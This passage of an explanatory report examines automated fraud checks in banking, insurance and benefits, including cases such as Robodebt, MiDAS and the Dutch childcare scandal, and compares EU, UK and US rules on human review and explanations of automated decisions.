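Jacqueline Huskey, a black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in December 2022 after a dispute over hail damage to her roof. She alleges that the company uses software to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and that the software subjects black customers to more checks and longer delays. Her evidence includes a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, roughly 150 of them black. Black respondents were 39 per cent more likely than white ones to say they had to send in extra paperwork.

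If accurate, the survey shows a gap in how State Farm treats its customers, but not that software caused it. Company staff also handle claims, and the two groups might have had different kinds of damage. Only State Farm's records could show the cause. In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let a housing discrimination claim continue. At that stage the judge had to assume that the alleged facts were true. State Farm denies discriminating, and by 2025 no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

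### Why scandals are poor evidence of how often harm happens

The four proven cases show how an automated check can harm people, but they give almost no evidence of how often this happens, because they were noticed only after they went wrong. Nobody knows how many similar systems worked tolerably, how much fraud those systems stopped, or how many others failed without anyone finding out.

Errors by people working alone are much less likely to become scandals. If 1,000 loan officers each wrongly refused one customer a week, they would make 52,000 wrongful refusals a year, several times the number of human-assisted errors in Michigan. But each officer would have her own reasons, so no single rule would link the refusals, and few of the customers would know they had been treated unfairly. Bank of America's customers could sue together because the same filter had refused all of them in the same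 way. Automation can therefore spread a mistake to more people while leaving better evidence of it.

Small errors by computers also go unnoticed. A traveller whose card is wrongly declined uses another card, and no inquiry follows. The known cases concern people who needed the money to live on and had lawyers, journalists or politicians to take up their complaints. These cases do not show that automated checks are worse than checks by people, or that fraud checks on ordinary payments do as much damage.

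### Missing review and failed review

A rule requiring a person to review each case would have forbidden Bank of America's system, Robodebt and the fully automated part of MiDAS as they stood, because they had no reviewer. It would have allowed the Dutch model, because an official checked every application the model selected. It would also have allowed the Michigan cases in which staff took some part, although 44 per cent of those fraud findings were wrong.

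Some people with the power to intervene had been warned. The bank's own presentation, the Dutch legal adviser's memorandum and the Australian legal advice all identified the problem while much of the harm could still have been prevented. System oversight failed in these cases, and more case reviewers would not have made up for the lack of a manager willing to stop the system.

| Case | Human review before the decision | What brought it to light | People affected | Main remedy |
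|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Missing | Customers' lawsuits, then regulators | Over 100,000 | Fines of $225 million, refunds; lawsuits continue |
| MiDAS, computer alone | Missing | Claimants' lawyers, then a state review | About 34,200 wrong findings | Refunds, staff decisions from 2015, $20 million settlement |
| Robodebt | Missing, with the checking left to recipients | Tribunal rulings and test cases | About 433,000 | Refunds, cancelled debts, compensation |
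| MiDAS, with staff | Present but failed | As above | About 9,900 wrong findings | As above |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Present but failed; officials reportedly not told the reasons for a score | Lawyer, ombudsman, members of parliament, journalists | More than 40,000 parents | At least €30,000 each |
| State Farm (alleged) | Unclear | Customer's lawsuit and a survey | Not established | None; undecided by 2025 |

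## What the law requires

Few laws require a person to review each case before an automated decision takes effect. European data protection law mostly gives people a right to human review afterwards, if they ask for it. The EU's AI Act will require people to supervise certain systems, but not most fraud checks. American law requires banks to investigate theft reports and lenders to give reasons for denying credit, but it does not require a person to do either.

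### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 covers solely automated decisions that have legal effects on someone or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats the article as a ban, so the person affected does not have to object first. A firm may still decide automatically in three situations:

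- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets out safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

A firm can therefore comply with Article 22 in two ways. It can have a person properly review each case before deciding, so that the article does not apply. Or it can decide automatically under an exception, in which case it usually has to offer an appeal. Article 22 does not require oversight of the system. Only a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, calls on firms to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

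Whether a fraud check falls under Article 22 depends on how seriously it affects the customer. Automatically refusing a €200 camera order probably does not affect the buyer enough, but a three-week freeze on the account that receives her wages almost certainly does. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant enough effect.

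The same recital lists fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Banks cannot treat this as a general permission, because a recital authorises nothing by itself. EU rules do require payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud, but they do not expressly allow firms to make decisions with serious effects without human involvement. Relying on the contract exception is legally safer for a bank, and it gives the customer a right to human review.

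The contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR is easy to justify for a card payment but harder for a loan application that takes days, since a person could assess it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to allow automated decisions under this exception even where a person could have made them. The AI legislation that the EU adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery but did not change Article 22.

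### When a score counts as the decision

A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit bureau Schufa gave the lender negative information about her. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), when she asked Schufa what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not Schufa, had made the decision.

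The German court that heard her case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it. The score normally determined whether a lender would offer a contract, and on what terms.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract, National Law Review reports. This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court sent the case back to the German court, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exemption for credit scoring, Michalsons notes. The German court had doubted this because the German provision regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

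The ruling probably reaches companies that sell fraud scores. If a bank closes every account that a supplier scores above 900, the supplier has in effect made the decision. Article 22 then applies to the supplier, which has no contract with the customer, so the contract exception is hard to use.

The law is less clear when an analyst looks at the score first. DWP staff cleared most of the requests for advances that their model flagged, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on the flag. The Spanish police officers who nearly always followed their system's recommendation look more like the lenders in the Schufa case. But staff may also agree with a system often because it is usually right, so a firm in that position would need other evidence of independent judgement, such as test cases in which its staff overruled deliberately wrong scores.

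The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the firm should treat the system as if it operated on its own. The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, but the advice is prudent after the Schufa judgment.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the CJEU decided that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The small sum suggests that a decision need not involve much money to fall under these rules.

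The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, stresses that the customer must be able to tell which of her data the company used. A formula or a long technical description is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the result communicated to CK differed from the real one, the company had to explain the real one.

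The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A list of Shapley values does not do this. In the earlier example of a payment to a foreign payee, the bank would tell the customer that the same payment from her usual device would have scored 0.06. She could then reply that she has just bought a phone.

A fraudster could use the same information by sending the next payment from a stolen phone. The judgment deals with the related problem of trade secrets. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side. The Court did not accept an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever business secrets were at stake. A bank that cited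 fraud prevention to refuse every explanation might therefore struggle in court, although the GDPR allows national laws to limit access rights to prevent crime.

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its main requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk, which the Commission has estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. The list in Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits and when to reduce, stop or reclaim them.

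Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its results, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm or agency that uses the system, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

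These duties match most of the EDPS's conditions for real oversight, but the Act sets no minimum review time per case. It also does not require anyone to review each credit or benefits decision before it takes effect. A lender could comply with a fully automatic system as long as qualified staff monitored it and could overrule it. The Act requires human confirmation of individual results only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally check each match.

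#### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases analysts must clear in an hour and what happens to them if they are wrong.

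They see a risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a warning to the manual. The Act does not warn against rejecting good advice, so a provider could also design the system to encourage too much doubt. Reviewers would then overrule correct results, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. The lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored their model's advice, so a warning about automation bias would have helped them little.

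Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result. This seems better than relying on warnings, although standards based on laboratory research would share its weaknesses, including its lack of evidence about professionals in their normal jobs.

#### The delay to December 2027

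The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that the technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the Act, so compliance would have cost more than expected.

A system already in use before the new date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. If a supplier first sells a credit-scoring product to one bank in November 2027, another bank can install the same product in 2029 without meeting the duties, as long as the design has not changed significantly. Lenders that retrain their models every few months will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, so a benefit agency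 could run an old model for almost three years after banks have to comply for new ones.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The EU did not postpone the article granting this right, but the rules defining which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then.

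One change in the 2026 regulation immediately affects fraud checks. Firms may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in AI systems that are not high-risk, if this is strictly necessary. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the records, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. A bank could therefore test its fraud model by ethnic group, although the regulation does not require it to. It could still use the method from Amsterdam, where outsiders wrote the tests and the city returned only totals, because that does not involve passing on the records.

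### The exception for fraud detection

The entry on creditworthiness in Annex III excludes AI systems used to detect financial fraud. A recital adds that systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but it gives no argument for this. Defenders of the exception can offer several:

- EU payment law already requires banks to look for fraud, and financial supervisors already inspect how they do it.
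- Fraudsters change their methods quickly, and paperwork for each major change to a model would slow the response.
- The Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a public database, which might help criminals.
- Victims of fraud also have rights, and a slower check protects them less.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so the argument that nobody can review payments fast enough fails. A fraud team that monitors its system, adjusts the thresholds and can release a blocked payment already does much of what the article requires. The point about registration is also weak, since a database entry need not reveal any thresholds. The argument about speed of response is better, because a bank that detects a new kind of fraud needs to change its model within days.

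The main objection to the exception is that a wrong accusation of fraud can do as much damage as a poor credit score. A low score prevents someone from getting a loan, but a frozen bank account may leave them unable to pay the rent. Besides removing the requirement for human oversight, the exception frees providers from the duties to examine their training data for bias, keep records, and test for accuracy. Given how much bias the tests on fraud data sets found, customers are probably harmed more by the missing bias checks than by the missing rules on overseers.

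#### Where fraud ends and credit risk begins

The exception also depends on telling fraud from ordinary default, which lenders cannot always do. Some borrowers take out a loan with no intention of repaying it, which lenders call first-party fraud. In the records, they look the same as borrowers who lost their jobs in the first month, since both missed every payment. A lender could train a model to predict which applicants will never make a payment, call it fraud detection and claim the exception, even though all the high-risk duties would apply if it called the same model a credit score.

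The annex's exemption covers any system used to detect financial fraud, while the recital's covers only systems that EU law provides for. On the narrower reading, a lender would have to point to an EU law that calls for its model. That would be easy for payment monitoring and hard for a model that predicts missed loan payments. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override its text, so the narrower reading is uncertain. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and these could settle such cases.

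#### Why deleting the exception would change little

The fraud exception is part of an entry that covers only creditworthiness. A system that checks card payments for fraud does not assess whether someone can repay a loan, so the entry would not cover it even without the exception. Nor would the insurance entry cover checks on home or car insurance claims, because it is limited to risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Deleting the exception would mainly affect fraud models used on loan applications.

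The EU would need to add an entry to the annex to bring account freezes under the Act. The Act lets the Commission do this without new legislation if the risk is comparable to that of systems already listed. An entry limited to decisions that cut people off from their accounts or an insurance payout would cover the most damaging errors without covering card payments.

The exception does not cover benefit checks, since it appears only in the entry on credit. It is less certain that every benefit-fraud model is high-risk. A model that recommends stopping a payment clearly is. An agency might argue that a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check is not, because it only chose which applications to investigate, but the better view is that investigating an application is part of evaluating the applicant's eligibility.

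### Money-laundering checks from July 2027

The clearest duty in EU law to involve a person before a decision comes from the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, which applies from 10 July 2027. Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, describes it as an addition to the GDPR and not a replacement for it. Article 76(5) lets banks and other regulated firms use automated decisions, including those made with AI, on certain conditions. The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its required customer checks. The following decisions also need "meaningful human intervention":

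- starting, refusing or continuing a relationship with a customer
- carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer
- making the checks on a customer stricter or lighter

The human intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. This standard is stronger than the AI Act's, since a reviewer who never changes anything would have trouble meeting it. The regulation does not define "meaningful", so the first disputes will probably be about how much time and information a reviewer needs.

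The duty could be expensive, because it covers changes in the level of checks as well as account closures. Suppose a bank has ten million customers and its model recommends a change for 2 per cent of them each year. Spending five minutes on each of those 200,000 changes would take about 16,700 hours, a year's work for about ten full-time staff.

The list also leaves out a bank's refusal to send an existing customer's transfer, and the closing of an alert. An AI agent in an EU bank could therefore dismiss alerts by itself, as long as a person took part in any decision to close an account. A bank that missed real laundering this way would still be breaking its duty to report suspicions.

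#### A right to reasons with the main reason missing

Customers can get an explanation of these decisions and challenge them, except when a decision involves a suspicion report. Article 73 forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has assessed her transactions for a possible report, or that it has made or will make one. If a bank closes an account because of a report, its explanation must not reveal the report.

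Suppose a shop owner deposits €9,000 in cash every Friday. The bank suspects him of laundering money and closes the account, but the cash comes from a weekly market. If the bank tells him only that his account no longer fits its policy, he cannot know that a receipt from the market would explain the cash. The bank can avoid some of this harm by asking about the cash before it becomes suspicious, since routine questions about a customer's income reveal no suspicion.

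The regulation also protects staff from retaliation for reporting suspicions. It does not similarly protect an analyst who mistakenly clears a customer, although fear of blame is one reason reviewers are reluctant to overrule a system.

Banks that share information about suspicious customers with each other may share an AI system's output only if the process was subject to adequate human oversight. A bank may not refuse a customer because of another bank's information without first assessing that information. This should stop one bank's false positive from automatically leading other banks to refuse the customer.

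### New EU rules on payments and loans

Under the EU's current payment law, a bank that blocks a card over suspected fraud must tell the customer and give the reasons, unless that would compromise security or break another law. A bank that refuses a payment order must, where possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake. Neither rule requires a person to be involved. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, a record that her card was used does not necessarily prove that she authorised it, so a filter like Bank of America's, which treated every withdrawal with a PIN as genuine, would have been hard to defend in Europe.

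A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. It strengthens the duty to monitor payments and makes banks bear more of the losses from certain scams, which gives them a financial reason to block more payments. It also gives customers access to human support, so that they are not limited to chatbots. Banks will have to comply only after the regulation is formally adopted and a transition period ends.

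The rules are more developed for loans. From 20 November 2026, a revised EU directive on consumer credit gives people a right to human intervention if a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. They may ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. These rights largely repeat those in the GDPR, but people no longer need to argue about what counts as a solely automated decision.

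### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains that they allow automated decisions with safeguards, unless a decision uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Those decisions remain banned, with narrow exceptions. Littler calls the difference from EU law significant.

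A firm that takes a significant decision automatically must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask and allow them to contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. In judging this, the firm must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

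The change makes little difference to a bank that refuses its own customer, since the bank could usually have relied on the contract exception. It matters more for companies that have no contract with the customer, such as credit bureaus and suppliers of fraud scores, because they no longer need a special exception.

The 2025 Act also lets firms use personal data to prevent crime without the usual step of weighing their interests against the customer's. But a firm that skips this step must involve a person in significant decisions, so a bank that wants to freeze accounts without a reviewer still has to weigh those interests.

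Other UK rules give bank customers a right to reasons. Since October 2024, a bank that suspects a scam may hold a transfer for up to about four working days, but it must tell the customer why and what information it needs. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, with exceptions where it suspects serious crime.

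### The United States

No federal law gives Americans a general right to human review of automated decisions. Separate laws cover parts of the process.

Regulation E implements the federal law on electronic payments. If a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank must investigate within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The limits are longer in some cases. The bank must prove that the transfer was authorised, and if it rejects the claim, it must explain its findings and offer the documents it relied on. A court can triple the damages if the bank did not investigate in good faith.

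Regulation E requires an investigation but does not require a person to conduct it. A program that examined the location, the device and the customer's history might satisfy the rule. The Bank of America filter plainly did not. The 2022 order bars the bank from refusing reports solely because of an automated filter, which is unusually direct for an American requirement, but it binds only that bank. Regulation E also does little for an honest customer whose payment a bank refuses to make, because it mainly covers payments that went through and should not have.

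#### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to respond to a loan application within 30 days. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and the lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or a low score. The CFPB explained in 2022 that the same requirement applies to lenders using complex algorithms, so a lender should not use a model if it cannot identify the reasons for a refusal.

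The regulation gives people a right to reasons when a bank refuses them a new credit card, but usually not when it declines a shop or hotel purchase on a card they already have.

#### When benefits stop

Constitutional law provides the strongest American right to a human hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may not stop welfare payments without first giving the recipient notice of the reasons, a chance to answer in person, and a decision by an impartial official. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing.

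Courts now weigh three factors: the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. A benefit model's precision and the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct bear directly on the second factor, so a state that had never measured them would have little evidence to give the court on it.

### Guidance on supervising models

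Financial supervisors also issue guidance, which is not law but influences inspections. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have their models challenged by qualified people who had not built them, and asked for monitoring after launch and checks on models bought from suppliers. This system oversight covers fraud models as well as credit scores. The OCC loosened its expectations for smaller banks in October 2025, telling them that it does not require them to validate every model each year.

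Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would ask firms to list their AI systems, assess how serious a failure of each would be, and match their controls to the risk, including those for human oversight, fairness and explanations. The proposal has no exception for fraud detection, so the controls on a minor payment check and an automatic account freeze would differ according to the damage each could do. The regulator's 2018 principles already ask firms to give customers a way to query and appeal decisions made with AI.

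### Using age, sex or ethnicity in a fraud model

Human review does not make a discriminatory model lawful. EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnicity or sex in access to goods and services but leaves age to national law. The UK's Equality Act covers age but exempts financial services, provided that any age-based risk assessment relies on relevant and reliable information. In the US, Regulation B lets lenders use age in a statistically sound credit score if being 62 or over does not count against an applicant. A bank that refused older applicants more often because thieves impersonate older people would therefore face different rules in each place.

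If a model discriminates indirectly, through proxies, EU and UK law requires the firm to show that the model is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about whether the model is proportionate. In the earlier example of separate thresholds for two age groups, equalising false positive rates would only slightly reduce the fraud the bank catches, which supports the older group's complaint. But it would also wrongly refuse many more younger people, and a court would have to weigh both effects.

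American policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove such claims from Regulation B. A customer harmed by a proxy would then have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, which an outsider can rarely do when nobody chose the proxy deliberately.

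### Four decisions compared

The table assumes that a computer takes each decision and the customer has done nothing wrong.

| Decision | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked payment | No person needed first. The bank normally gives reasons. Human review on request if the effect is serious. | Much the same. The bank may hold a suspected scam payment for a few days. | No person needed and usually no reasons for a declined card. The bank must investigate reported thefts. |
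| Closed account | Notice, usually two months. From July 2027, human involvement before closure in money-laundering checks, with explanation and challenge. | For new contracts, 90 days' notice and specific reasons, with exceptions for suspected crime. Human review on request if the decision was automated. | No general right to reasons or review. If a consumer report was used, the customer can learn its source and dispute errors. |
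| Refused loan | Explanation and human review on request. Supervision of the system from December 2027. | Information, a chance to respond, and human review on request. | Specific reasons within 30 days, at least on request. No right to a person. |
| Stopped benefit | National law must authorise the automated decision and provide safeguards. Supervision of the system from December 2027, or August 2030 for older systems. | The law allows a computer to decide. The claimant can ask for reconsideration, then appeal to a tribunal. | For basic welfare, a hearing before an official before payments stop. For some other benefits, afterwards. |

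Nobody in the first row has a right to human review of a minor refusal, although offering it would take little staff time. The online merchant automatically declined about 7,400 payments in eight weeks. If one customer in ten appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, reviews would take about 15 hours a week. The merchant would also have to tell customers that a fraud check was the reason their payment was declined.

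### Enforcement so far

Regulators have punished firms more often for failing to explain automated decisions than for poor human review. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for not telling a man with a high income and a good credit score why its system had rejected his credit card application. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining similar refusals.

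Courts can also strike down the law behind a system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The court ruled this way even though people were supposed to investigate anyone SyRI flagged.

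American penalties have been much larger. In December 2022 the CFPB reached a $3.7 billion settlement with Wells Fargo over many kinds of misconduct, including freezing more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter suspected fraudulent deposits. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The bureau has been less active since 2025, when it dropped a lawsuit accusing three large banks of mishandling fraud reports on the payment service Zelle. States have taken on some of the enforcement. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it accused of using an AI model that disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants and of giving inaccurate reasons for refusals.

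A regulator can easily prove that a firm gave no explanation, because the customer has the letter. It is harder to prove that a reviewer approved whatever the computer recommended, because the regulator needs to know how long she spent on the review, how often she disagreed and which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the same difficulty with the AI Act, because nobody can establish the right answer for many decisions, and a single mistake does not show that the reviewer was biased towards the machine. Unless firms have to test their reviewers and keep the results, regulators will find it easier to check that a firm has a reviewer than to check whether she affects its decisions.
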